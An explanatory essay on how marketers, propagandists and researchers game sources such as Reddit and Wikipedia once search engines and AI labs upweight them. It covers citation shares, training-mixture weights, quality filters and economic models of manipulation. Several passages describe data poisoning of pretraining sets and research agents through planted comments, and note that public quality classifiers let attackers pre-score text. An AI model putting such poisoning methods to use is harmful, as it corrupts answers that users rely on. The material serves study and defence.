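# How quickly trusted data sources are gamed once search engines and AI labs give them extra weight

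## What it means to favour a source, and how the cycle of gaming runs

Search engines and AI companies favour some sources by ranking, quoting and training on them far more than their size would explain, usually because they consider these sources authentic or accurate. The best-known examples are the discussion site Reddit and the encyclopedia Wikipedia, and hand-picked datasets for training language models are another. Marketers, spammers and propagandists try to get their messages into favoured sources because the messages have more influence there. How soon they start trying matters to anyone deciding what a search engine should favour or what a model should learn from.

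Reddit shows the whole cycle. It consists of many communities, or subreddits, where mostly anonymous members post and volunteer moderators remove what breaks the rules. For years people who found Google frustrating added the word "reddit" to their searches, a habit that 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described in 2024. Reddit's own figure, which Social Media Today passed on, is more than 32 billion such searches in 2023 alone. Google followed its users. In Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit*, a notice of February 2024, the company praised the site's "authentic, human conversations" and announced direct access to its data, for display and for training. By May 2026 Reddit was the domain that ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI products cited most, according to data from the marketing-software company Semrush in The Verge's *Can Reddit fend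 off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*

Sellers came to Reddit too. The Verge describes an account that answered a question about one skincare spray by praising another and giving the concentration of its active ingredient. The account had left similar messages in threads about unrelated products. Nobody established whether the manufacturer, a marketing firm or a bot ran it. A member warned the community, and a moderator began holding every post about the brand for review. Then, in August 2026, Reddit's share of the sources ChatGPT cites fell to about a seventh of its earlier level within days, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). OpenAI has not explained why.

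### The terms

A trusted source is a site, community or dataset that a platform or AI lab treats as more authentic or accurate than the average web page, though it may still be wrong. Upweighting is giving a source more influence than its share of the web would, by ranking it higher, citing it more or repeating it in training. A source can be upweighted without a rule that names it. A Google spokesperson told The Verge that Reddit "gets no special preference" in ranking, and there may well be no rule that names Reddit. But a system that favours first-hand accounts still upweights Reddit if it finds a lot of them there, and this gives sellers the same reason to post on Reddit as an explicit rule would.

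Gaming a source means changing what it contains or displays to gain from the weight it carries, without improving what the platform meant to reward. Examples include fake reviews and bought votes that lift a genuine review above the others. Gaming is easiest where a source consists of user-generated content, which is text that members of the public can post or edit, because an attacker needs no special access to add a comment or make an edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, examined AI systems that run many searches and write cited reports on the results. Across 176 questions, user-generated content made up 17 to 23% of the web addresses that three open systems of this kind retrieved.

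Text from a source can reach an AI answer in two ways. In live retrieval, the system fetches web pages while it answers. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns from text gathered mostly from the web. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, stress that a model does not necessarily look up the sources it learned from, so a source can lose its weight in retrieval and keep it in training. A new comment can affect live retrieval as soon as a search engine indexes it, and stops doing so once the index reflects a moderator's deletion. Text gathered for pretraining has no effect until the next model, and deleting the original afterwards does not remove it from that model.

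Most open pretraining datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers then apply a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which pages enter the training set or how often each one appears. A quality filter is therefore a form of upweighting, even though the public never sees a ranking.

Economists describe what tends to follow with Goodhart's law, which holds that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975 while discussing monetary targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, and has called it a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. Later writers have applied it far beyond money. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use it for any metric that people optimise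 until more optimisation is useless or harmful.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, adds that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. This applies to Reddit, where a recommendation was decent evidence of an honest opinion partly because sellers had less reason to write one. When Google and the AI companies acted on that regularity, they changed the conditions under which they had observed it.

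### Five dates

Goodhart's sentence gives a direction but no speed. Measuring speed takes dates, and the useful ones are these:

1. The source gains weight.
2. Somebody first documents gaming.
3. Gaming becomes common.
4. The platform or the source responds, for instance with a ban, a filter or a new rule.
5. The platform withdraws the weight.

The lag is the time from the day a source gains weight to either the first documented gaming or the day gaming is common. These end points can be far apart, so a lag means little unless its end point is stated. In some cases the search engine or AI lab never withdraws the weight, and in others it does so without first responding in any way that outsiders can see.

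The day on which a source gains weight is often uncertain, because platforms keep their weights secret. In May 2023, Google announced in *Learn from others' experiences with more perspectives on Search* that its ranking system would "soon" show more "hidden gems", such as a comment in a forum thread. That autumn it told the trade site Search Engine Roundtable that the change was not live. Less than a month later, in November, it told the same site that the change had started to roll out months before. In January 2024, *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) reported a complaint from Lily Ray, a search-marketing executive, that spammers were exploiting the change in every forum they could find. Her complaint appeared eight months after the May announcement and two months after the November confirmation. Google's users had been favouring Reddit by hand for years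 before either date.

Outsiders have even less evidence about AI products. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, tried to find out whether OpenAI had changed ChatGPT's instructions to discourage the use of Reddit, but could not. Promptwatch, the company that measured the August 2026 fall, told its readers to treat the size of the drop as provisional because it could not rule out a fault in its own data collection. Klonick and DiResta describe an earlier fall, in September 2025, that outsiders took weeks to find a leading explanation for. The explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 results at once. Semrush doubted that this change alone could explain a drop that large.

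Reddit is not the only source to have lost citations this way. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had dropped by up to 90% while the publishers' Google rankings held steady. A platform can give a source less weight for reasons unrelated to gaming, so a fall in citations does not by itself show that anyone noticed manipulation.

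The date of the first documented gaming is also flawed, because it comes late. Successful gaming looks like ordinary opinion, so mostly clumsy attempts get recorded. In 2026, after reports about a marketing agency's work for the rock band Geese, moderators of the music subreddit r/indieheads re-examined their members. Within a week they had found four accounts that they believe secretly belonged to record labels, The Verge reports. A medical-supplements subreddit recognised that it was under attack after publicity about the work of Zhang and colleagues. Even when a company publishes its method, detection may not be quick. The marketing-software company OtterlyAI ran four subreddits with engagement it had injected itself, collected 474 AI citations and published how it had done so. Reddit removed all four subreddits only afterwards, according to the company's own account, *Reddit GEO in 2026*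 (Tousseyn, 2026).

So where the starting date is firm, a measured lag is best read as an upper limit. But the lag can look too short if it counts spam that wasn't a reaction to the extra weight, such as posts from before the weight arrived. Covert self-promotion on Reddit is older than any of Google's changes, so a case should count only if something ties it to the weight. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, from June 2026, reports one such case. The moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and longevity, banned new posts about peptides because, they wrote, companies were using the community to reach AI search engines. The moderators are inferring the companies' motives, but they see the posts at first hand.

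When gaming becomes "common" is a matter of judgement, but a price list is a fair sign. EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that one agency charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or very roughly $25 to $70 each. Platforms' own counts are harder to interpret because they rise when detection improves as well as when spam grows. For example, Reddit said in July 2026 that its AI was catching 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing 'slop' with its own AI*.

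### Who games a source, and why

Most of the documented cases are about money, but the people involved need different things. An affiliate needs clicks, because they earn a commission when a reader follows their link and buys. 404 Media's 2024 article describes a YouTube instructor who taught viewers to find Reddit pages that already rank high on Google, buy an old account with a good record, and comment on those pages with an affiliate link. He told viewers that upvotes, which drive the ranking, are "quite easy to manipulate". Marketers call this way of using pages that already rank parasite SEO (search engine optimisation, the craft of getting pages to rank).

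Marketers now practise generative engine optimisation, which means shaping web content so that AI systems cite or repeat it. Some specialists told The Verge that mentioning the brand is enough for this purpose, even without a link. Reddit moderators therefore lose one of their old clues to covert marketing, the product link with a tracking tag. Much of what brands do secretly on Reddit is astroturfing, which means paid or coordinated posts that pass for the independent opinions of ordinary people.

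Marketers also target Wikipedia. Pixel Envy's *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots* describes two odd mentions of the company Bellwether Coffee in the article on the coffee expert James Hoffmann. It traces them through the page's revision history to an employee of NP Digital, a marketing firm that had recommended treating Wikipedia as a marketing opportunity.

Propagandists want to make people believe something or feel angry, so they can keep going when a seller would stop for lack of sales. Moderators of r/Ukraine recall automated propaganda and organised manipulation, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures' summary of their testimony. Their accounts don't establish whether the campaigns were aimed at Reddit's readers or at the search engines and chatbots that use Reddit's content.

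Some people target the model itself through data poisoning, which means placing text where developers will collect it for training in order to change how the trained model behaves. Zhang and colleagues tested a counterpart for live retrieval, substituting altered search results in a simulation so that the real web was unaffected. Their hypothetical attacker wants the AI system to name a chosen product or idea, and doesn't try to spoil the rest of the report. Model attacks probably look more prominent in the record than they are in practice, because researchers publish successful attacks while sellers keep quiet.

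Finally, pranksters do it for fun. Their classic trick was Googlebombing, in which many people linked to a page with the same absurd or insulting phrase until Google returned that page in searches for the phrase.

### What does not count as gaming

A contributor with an interest in the outcome can still participate honestly, provided readers can see who is writing and the answer is informative. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) lists Sonos, GM, Spotify, Fidelity and Wayfair among companies that have gone on Reddit to correct the record or respond to customers. After catching the labels, the r/indieheads moderators offered them a verification scheme for posting under their own names, and dozens have signed up. Such companies may well hope that a chatbot will pick up what they write, but they have some of the first-hand information that the extra weight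 was supposed to reward. Subreddits that a brand sets up and moderates itself are a harder case, because the company decides which criticism stays, even if it is open about its ownership.

Errors that nobody planted should also be distinguished from gaming. The best-known example is from May 2024, just after Google extended AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, to everyone in the United States. Asked how to keep cheese from sliding off pizza, the feature suggested mixing about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce. Fortune (2024) traced the advice to an almost identically worded suggestion, apparently a joke, that a Reddit user had posted 11 years earlier.

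The person who wrote the joke gained nothing from its success and could not have been targeting a product that did not yet exist. The joke was written about a decade before its source was given extra weight, so a lag calculated from it would be negative. The case does show that a single old comment could appear in an answer without anyone promoting it, and someone with a product to sell could exploit the same weakness.

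Google blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums for answers of this kind in *AI Overviews*, its account of the affair. Another odd result, on how many rocks to eat, came from satire that a geological software company had republished. Almost nobody had asked that question before, and there was little serious text about it. Google also complained of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and of a very large number of faked screenshots. The screenshots were a prank on the public that did not change the sources, so they are not gaming either.

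Google then limited the use of user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice, so forums lost some of their weight because of a joke that no one had written for gain. Fortune (2024) reported that the glue advice reappeared in June 2024, this time in an AI Overview that cited news coverage of the original error.

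## How search engines and AI labs give a source extra weight

When Google limited forum posts in AI Overviews, it changed one setting in one product. Companies can adjust a source's weight separately in search ranking, live retrieval and training, and outsiders can observe some of these weights much better than others.

### Search results and live retrieval

Besides its "hidden gems" ranking change, Google has set aside space for forums. In September 2022 it added a "Discussions and forums" box to its results, and in 2023 it added a Perspectives filter that showed only posts from discussion boards, question-and-answer sites and social media. A thread in the box competes mainly with other threads, so it can reach the first page without outranking the shops, manufacturers and newspapers in the ordinary results.

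Live retrieval usually starts from a search engine too. The chatbot turns the user's question into one or more searches, opens some of the pages in the results and writes an answer from passages it extracts, citing some of those pages. If the search engine ranks Reddit high, the chatbot draws more on Reddit as well. The developer can also influence which sources the chatbot uses, for example by instructing the model to look for user reviews or by excluding a site.

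Citation share, the percentage of an AI search product's citations that go to one site, measures the combined result. Axios reported figures from the marketing platform Profound, which analysed more than a billion citations from ten AI products in September and October 2025. Reddit had 6.3% of the citations in Perplexity, 2.3% in Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% in ChatGPT, and was the second most cited platform overall, behind YouTube. The search-analytics company Ahrefs had found a figure of 5.5% for Google, but it measured the percentage of AI Overviews that cited Reddit at least once. The two figures are compatible because an overview can cite many pages.

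According to a Muck Rack report that Axios also cites, Claude tends to cite academic, federal and technical sources, ChatGPT tends to cite mainstream publications, and Gemini regularly cites Wikipedia, Quora and YouTube.

### Paid licences

Google announced a partnership with Reddit in February 2024 without disclosing the price, which Reuters reported was about $60 million a year. Reddit valued the data licences it had signed that January at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years, in the filing for its stock-market listing published the same week. OpenAI and Reddit announced an agreement in May 2024, also without disclosing the price. The Next Web reported that Google and OpenAI were both still paying Reddit in 2026.

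The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, also has a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which it launched in 2021. It named Google as a customer in 2022. Anyone may copy Wikipedia for free under its licence, so customers pay for fast and reliable delivery of the text.

A licence makes a source easier to use, but it does not determine how high the source ranks or how often a training run repeats it. Axios names only OpenAI and Google as Reddit's licensees, yet Reddit's share of citations was highest in Perplexity. The licences may matter more as a public signal, because marketers cannot see any company's ranking weights but can read that two of the largest AI companies pay for Reddit posts.

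### The early training recipes, 2019 and 2020

OpenAI used Reddit to choose training text before any of these deals. It needed a large amount of readable web text for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but found much of Common Crawl unintelligible. Checking a whole crawl by hand would have cost too much, so the company relied on choices Reddit users had already made.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used Reddit votes to choose web pages for WebText, the dataset described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They collected every page outside Reddit that was linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, the points a post earns from other users' votes. This gave them 45 million links. After they removed duplicates and cleaned the text, slightly over 8 million documents remained, totaling 40 gigabytes. They left out Wikipedia because so many other datasets already contained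 it.

The extra weight went to the pages that Reddit users linked to, not to the discussions on Reddit itself, which the dataset left out. A link needed only 3 karma to qualify, and the reason for the votes did not matter. Radford and colleagues took that score as a hint that users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

OpenAI published its minimum score for Reddit links in February 2019, in a footnote to *Better language models and their implications*, after it had finished collecting links for WebText. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes an enlarged version, WebText2, which added links from January to October 2018 with the same minimum and contained 20.3 million documents. Sellers were already promoting links on Reddit in those years, but they can hardly have been trying to meet a minimum that OpenAI had not yet announced.

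OpenAI trained GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, on a mixture of WebText2, Wikipedia, two collections of books and a filtered version of Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives the mixture. The amounts are in tokens, which are words and pieces of words, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion of them in all. "Passes" is the number of times training went through each source. The third column, calculated from the second, shows what each source's share would have been without weighting.

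| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 1% | 3% | 3.4 |

OpenAI chose these weights because it considered some sources better than others, and it accepted "a small amount of overfitting" (learning repeated text too closely) as a result. Later work suggests that repetition does little harm. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that when unique text is scarce, training on the same data up to four times is almost as good as training on new data.

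### How much a planted sentence would have counted

If someone had planted the same sentence in a Wikipedia article and on a crawled web page, and both copies had ended up in GPT-3's training data, training would have used the Wikipedia copy 3.4 times on average and the crawled copy 0.44 times. The crawled copy would therefore have had a slightly less than even chance of being used at all.

3.4 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 7.7

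So the Wikipedia sentence counted nearly eight times as much. The published columns do not match exactly. Multiplying out the rounded figures gives 3.0 passes for Wikipedia, which would make the ratio 6.8, and 3.5 for WebText2, where the paper has 2.9.

This comparison overstates the weight of a crawled page, because most crawled pages never reached the filtered set. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text and kept 570 gigabytes, about 1.3%. If an average page had a 1.3% chance of being kept, the model would have been trained on a sentence from it about 0.0056 times on average, and on the Wikipedia copy roughly 600 times as often. That ratio is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the starting size refers to compressed text and pages of different lengths may have been filtered at different rates. Both ratios also measure how often the model was trained on a sentence, which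 may not be proportional to how much it learned from it.

Most of that cut was the work of a classifier, since removing near-duplicates shrank the data by only about 10%. OpenAI trained the classifier to tell curated text, including WebText, Wikipedia and books, from unfiltered Common Crawl. It gave each page a score *s* between 0 and 1, and a weighted lottery then decided whether the page stayed. The program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution with its parameter set to 9, and kept the page if the number was larger than 1 − *s*. The chance of staying works out as

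(2 − *s*)⁻⁹

OpenAI selected pages partly at random so that a few unusual ones would get through. A page with a score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 0.

Reddit's voters and Wikipedia's editors influenced GPT-3 in two ways. The text they had favoured was repeated several times during training, and a page they had never seen was more likely to be included in the training data if it resembled that text.

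Other developers adopted the method. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset, used only pages linked from Reddit as its examples of good text when it filtered Common Crawl. With the lottery's parameter set to 3, a page with a score of 0 still had a one in eight chance of being kept. According to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), Google's PaLM and GLaM used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as the standard, and Meta's LLaMA used the pages that Wikipedia articles cite.

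### Classifiers that reward a kind of text

Developers of open datasets now rely heavily on classifiers of this sort. Many have reused one from DataComp-LM, a 2024 project for comparing ways to build training sets. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a dataset that adopted it, the classifier's examples of good text were high-scoring posts from r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a subreddit where members explain difficult subjects in simple language, and OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions with answers. Its bad examples were ordinary web pages.

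Reddit votes thus helped define quality again, this time through posts on Reddit itself. A page from any site is more likely to benefit if it reads like an answer in that subreddit. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built in the same way. It suggested that, because both collections of good examples consist of questions and answers, the classifier may have inadvertently learned to mark down news articles and other text in a different format, whatever their quality.

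FineWeb-Edu, another open dataset from 2024, selects pages for their educational value and favours no particular site. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the developers had the language model Llama 3 grade 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to imitate the grades, ran it over 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Training on only these pages markedly improved models' scores on tests of school and university knowledge.

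Even scoring pages for educational quality may indirectly favor a trusted source. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, although the rewriting was meant to leave the information unchanged.

### Current practice: Dolma 3

The fullest recent account of a training mixture is *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its data and code. The pretraining dataset is called Dolma 3, and its developers weighted the web text in it as follows:

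1. They took 104 Common Crawl snapshots, up to the end of 2024, and removed spam, non-English pages and duplicates. This reduced 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion.
2. They sorted the documents into 24 topics, such as politics or software development.
3. A classifier scored every document. Its good examples were the two collections from DataComp-LM plus two sets of chatbot conversations.
4. Within each topic they ranked the documents by score and cut the ranking into 20 equal tiers, which gave 480 groups.
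5. They decided how much of each topic to use by training many tiny models on different mixtures, and predicting from the results which mixture would do best on a set of tests.
6. For each topic they drew a curve that set how often to repeat each tier, with a maximum of seven times.

The example curve in *Olmo 3* drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the top 5% seven times. The developers rank documents within topics, so a page about politics is ranked only against other pages about politics. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) therefore applied a separate cutoff for each topic when they tested, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, whether planted comments survive this process.

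The topic weights came from results on tests of mathematics, code and question answering, and the best mixture had far more science and software than the web does. The search for that mixture did not measure whether a topic's pages are authentic or how easily somebody could plant text in them. *Olmix* (2026) studied how best to run this kind of search, again with 24 web topics, and judged the mixtures by 52 similar tests.

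Dolma 3 gives Wikipedia much less extra weight than GPT-3's training mixture did. Its pool held 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, and the final mixture held 2.51 billion, or 0.68 passes. Web pages got 0.55 passes on average, so the ratio is about 1.2, compared with 7.7 for GPT-3. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because GPT-3's crawled pages had already passed the classifier, while Dolma 3's pool includes pages that the classifier later rejected. Only about a third of the pool's web documents made it into the mixture, so the model was trained on these more than once on average, and a sentence on one of them probably counted for more than a sentence in Wikipedia. Text in a tier with seven repeats counted about ten times as much as text in Wikipedia.

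The sources that gained extra weight were mathematics and code. FineMath, a set of mathematical pages that another classifier had picked out of Common Crawl, got about 4.5 training passes, and a set of educational code got about 3.

Wikipedia made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's whole initial training mixture. Longpre and colleagues put its share at 76% for BERT, a 2018 Google model, and 4.5% for LLaMA. The share has fallen partly because Wikipedia has grown far more slowly than the datasets around it. The 0.04% figure is not a full measure of Wikipedia's influence on the finished model, because Olmo 3 also went through later training stages with different mixtures, and its developers prefer to save small, valuable sources for those.

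Some developers still set weights by source. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of openly licensed text, lists the weights used in the last phase of training its model, Comma. Open-access books, textbooks and the small cooking site Foodista each got two passes, while Common Crawl pages got 0.3. A sentence on Foodista therefore counted nearly seven times as much as one on a crawled page, which is close to the advantage Wikipedia had in GPT-3's training.

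Repeating by tier has spread beyond the Allen Institute. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) adopts Olmo 3's method with 20 tiers and a new classifier. It found that the smallest training runs did best with the top three tiers, or 15% of the text, and the largest with the top six, or 30%. If that pattern holds for even larger runs, the biggest models will be trained on a less selective set of web pages than experiments on small ones would suggest.

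### What outsiders can see

Anyone can read open recipes in full, including people who want to exploit them. The Allen Institute has released Dolma 3's quality classifier, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier is also free to download. A marketer or propagandist can score a draft with either one before publishing it. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who can run the public filtering tools but has no access to a lab's systems.

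The leading labs do not publish their current training mixtures. OpenAI has not released a table like GPT-3's for its present models, and Google and Anthropic do not disclose how often they train on Wikipedia, Reddit or any other source. Longpre and colleagues complained in 2023 that many of the most prominent models came without any documentation of how their developers had chosen the data. The open recipes are the best available guide to what the large labs do, but they may be a poor one, because a company with a Reddit licence, for instance, can train on text that an open project cannot use.

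Search and live retrieval are easier to watch from outside, because anyone can enter a query and look at the results. Tracking companies do this on a large scale, but they see only which pages a product cites. They cannot tell whether Reddit appears because the search engine ranked it high, because the developer asked for user opinions or because the question had no better answer elsewhere. They also disagree, as they did in autumn 2025 over how far ChatGPT had cut back on Reddit. A seller can still check whether a planted comment works by asking the chatbot, without knowing why it cites Reddit.

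## Why extra weight makes a source less informative

If a search engine ignored Reddit because of planted comments, it would also lose the site's honest recommendations. The best weight is usually somewhere between full trust and none, and it depends on how strongly sellers react to the weight.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) worked out, for a simple case, how much weight a decision-maker should give to data that other people can alter. The decision-maker could be a search engine that reads websites or a shopping site that uses customer reviews. Their main result is that the decision-maker should give the data less weight than a statistical analysis of the same data would recommend.

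### Weight and gaming in one equation

Take a shopping site that scores products by their customer ratings, some of which are fake. The model needs five quantities:

- η (eta) is a product's true quality, for example its average rating from genuine buyers.
- x is the rating that the platform observes, fake reviews included.
- β (beta) is the weight that the platform gives to x.
- γ (gamma) is the seller's gaming ability, which covers both skill at faking reviews and willingness to do it.
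- m is manipulability, or how far sellers in general can shift the rating for a given reward.

The platform gives each product a score, Y = βx + β₀, and wants Y to be as close as possible to η. The constant β₀ lets it subtract the average amount of inflation from every score.

A seller profits from a higher score but has to pay for the fake reviews. Frankel and Kartik set this cost at (x − η)² / (2mγ), so it rises with the square of the distance between the observed rating and the true one. One more point of observed rating is worth β to the seller and costs (x − η) / (mγ). A seller who knows the rule keeps adding reviews until the two are equal, which gives

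x = η + mβγ

If β is zero, nobody fakes reviews and the observed rating equals true quality. If the platform doubles β, every seller fakes twice as much.

To find the platform's error, put this x into the score and subtract η:

Y − η = β₀ − (1 − β)η + mβ²γ

The last term contains β squared because extra weight does damage twice. Sellers game more, and the platform lets more of their gaming through into the score. With the best choice of β₀ the errors average out to zero, and the mean squared error, or loss, is

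Loss = (1 − β)² Var(η) + m²β⁴ Var(γ) − 2(1 − β)mβ² Cov(η, γ)

Var is variance, which measures how widely products differ in quality or sellers in gaming ability. Cov is covariance, which is positive if sellers of better products also tend to be better at gaming. The first term is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality, and it shrinks as β approaches 1. The second is the loss from mistaking gaming for quality, and it grows with the fourth power of β.

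### Naive trust, re-estimation and commitment

The formula is easiest to follow with m and both variances set to 1 and the covariance set to 0. The loss is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴

Frankel and Kartik give the best weights for this case. The illustrative losses below are calculated from their formula, in arbitrary units, and do not describe Reddit or any other real source.

A naive platform studies the ratings before anyone has a reason to fake them. It finds that x matches η exactly, so it sets β to 1. Sellers respond, and the loss is 1.00. The loss would also have been 1.00 if the platform had ignored the ratings and given every product the same average score, so fully trusting the ratings eliminated the benefit of having them.

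A more careful platform notices the problem and estimates the weight again. It checks the true quality of a sample of products and runs a regression to find the straight line that best predicts quality from the observed rating. In this example the line's slope is 1 / (1 + β²), where β is the weight to which sellers have adapted. After a weight of 1, the regression gives 0.5. Sellers fake less at 0.5, so the ratings predict quality better and the next regression gives 0.8. The weights that follow are about 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and they eventually settle at 0.68. This is the fixed point, where running the regression again gives the same weight. The loss there is 0.318, slightly more than the 0.313 from staying at 0.5.

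Frankel and Kartik's better rule is to commit to a fixed weight of 0.59, even though a regression on the resulting data would give a weight of 0.74. The loss is then 0.289. They divide the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the platform used the ratings it receives as well as possible. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using them less well.

| Weight β | How the platform gets there | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
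|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the ratings | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 | Re-estimates until nothing changes | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 | Trusts the ratings fully | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

At the fixed point the platform is making the best use of the ratings, so a small cut in the weight causes almost no misallocation. It also makes sellers fake less, which improves the ratings straight away. The platform therefore does best with a weight somewhat below the fixed point, where a further cut would lose as much from misallocation as it would gain from better ratings.

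The better rule looks like a mistake to anyone who checks it. Suppose an engineer at a platform that uses a weight of 0.59 tries 0.74, the weight given by the regression. The loss falls from 0.289 to 0.258 until sellers react, then rises to 0.370 once they have adapted, which is worse than before the change. A trial that ends before sellers adapt will therefore make too high a weight look better.

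Commitment improves on the fixed point by only about 9% here, and most of the gain over full trust comes from reacting to gaming at all. Commitment can help much more in other cases. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme one, in which the worst sites are almost always the keenest to game. For particular values of the other quantities, the fixed point is then barely better than ignoring the data, while commitment gets close to a perfect result. They find some negative relation between quality and keenness to game plausible for fake reviews, since an unscrupulous seller may also cut corners on the product.

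Manipulability matters more than the choice between these two rules. If m is 0.1 instead of 1, the best weight in the same example is 0.98 and the loss is 0.01. If m is 10, the best weight is 0.16 and the loss is 0.77, so even the best weight removes less than a quarter of the error that comes from ignoring the source. With two sources, weight should move towards the one that is harder to manipulate.

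### A simulation of repeated retraining

Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification. According to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), an early paper by Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters (2016) explored how much worse a classifier can become when people game it. The 2016 paper also showed that designing a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case, but it gave an efficient method for some kinds of manipulation cost.

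Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight designed a method for use on real data, first published as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). To build their robust rule, they estimate how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour, then choose the weights that will predict best after people have responded to them. This puts Frankel and Kartik's commitment into practice for several signals at once.

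A simulation compared ordinary regression with the robust rule for deciding how much a policymaker should pay each person based on three behaviours. The first behaviour is by far the best guide to the right payment, but it is also the easiest for people to change. Ordinary regression gave it a weight of about 3, and the mean squared error rose from 0.27 before anyone manipulated their behaviour to about 3,961 once people had responded. The robust rule gave the same behaviour a weight of 0.5, and its error after people responded was 1.94.

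On data from before anyone responded, the robust rule's error was 9.2, 34 times that of ordinary regression. A developer choosing between the two rules by their accuracy on past data would have rejected the robust one.

Many companies deal with gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it from time to time. In the simulation, retraining on all the data collected brought the error down to 626 after one round, 8.4 after two and 4.4 after three, but took about a thousand rounds to come close to the robust rule. Retraining on only the latest data never produced a stable rule. The weight on the first behaviour alternated between high and low because each rule fitted the behaviour that the previous rule had produced.

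The 2025 version's slightly different simulation shows how large these swings can be. The error was 4,198 for ordinary regression, 1,491 after the first retraining and 4,215 after the second. A thousand rounds later it was still jumping between about 8,400 and 1,100, while the robust rule's error was 6.86. Each new rule fitted its own training data well, so the policymaker would have had no warning.

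Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show how badly standard methods can fail, so the simulation doesn't show how often they do. It also assumes that the policymaker knows what manipulation costs. When the 2020 simulation gave the policymaker cost estimates that were double the true values and left out the links between behaviours, the robust rule's error rose from 1.94 to 10.8. That was still far below ordinary regression's error, and two rounds of retraining cut it to 2.5.

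### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to see how real people respond. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that base loan decisions partly on how applicants use their phones. The researchers could not lend money, so they built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and paid small rewards. An initial survey recorded each participant's income and other characteristics.

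Each week a participant received one of three kinds of task:

1. In control weeks they had nothing to do, which showed how they normally used their phones.
2. In simple challenges the app paid for one behaviour, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the rate at random to measure the cost of manipulation.
3. In complex challenges a participant could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they were, say, a high earner.

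For the complex challenges, the app's rule (standard or robust) and whether the participant could see the formula were both set at random. Participants who could see the formula also got a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Every formula used at most three behaviours so that people could follow it on a small screen.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) lists measurements of how hard each behaviour is to change, with higher numbers meaning harder. The figure is 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call, 1.11 for receiving a call and 6.04 for each different person who texts you. In the model, the response to a given payment is inversely proportional to this figure, so the same payment per action should produce roughly 14 times as many extra texts as extra calls. Behaviour that depends on other people was generally harder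 to change. The participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation about twice as easy as the one at the 10th.

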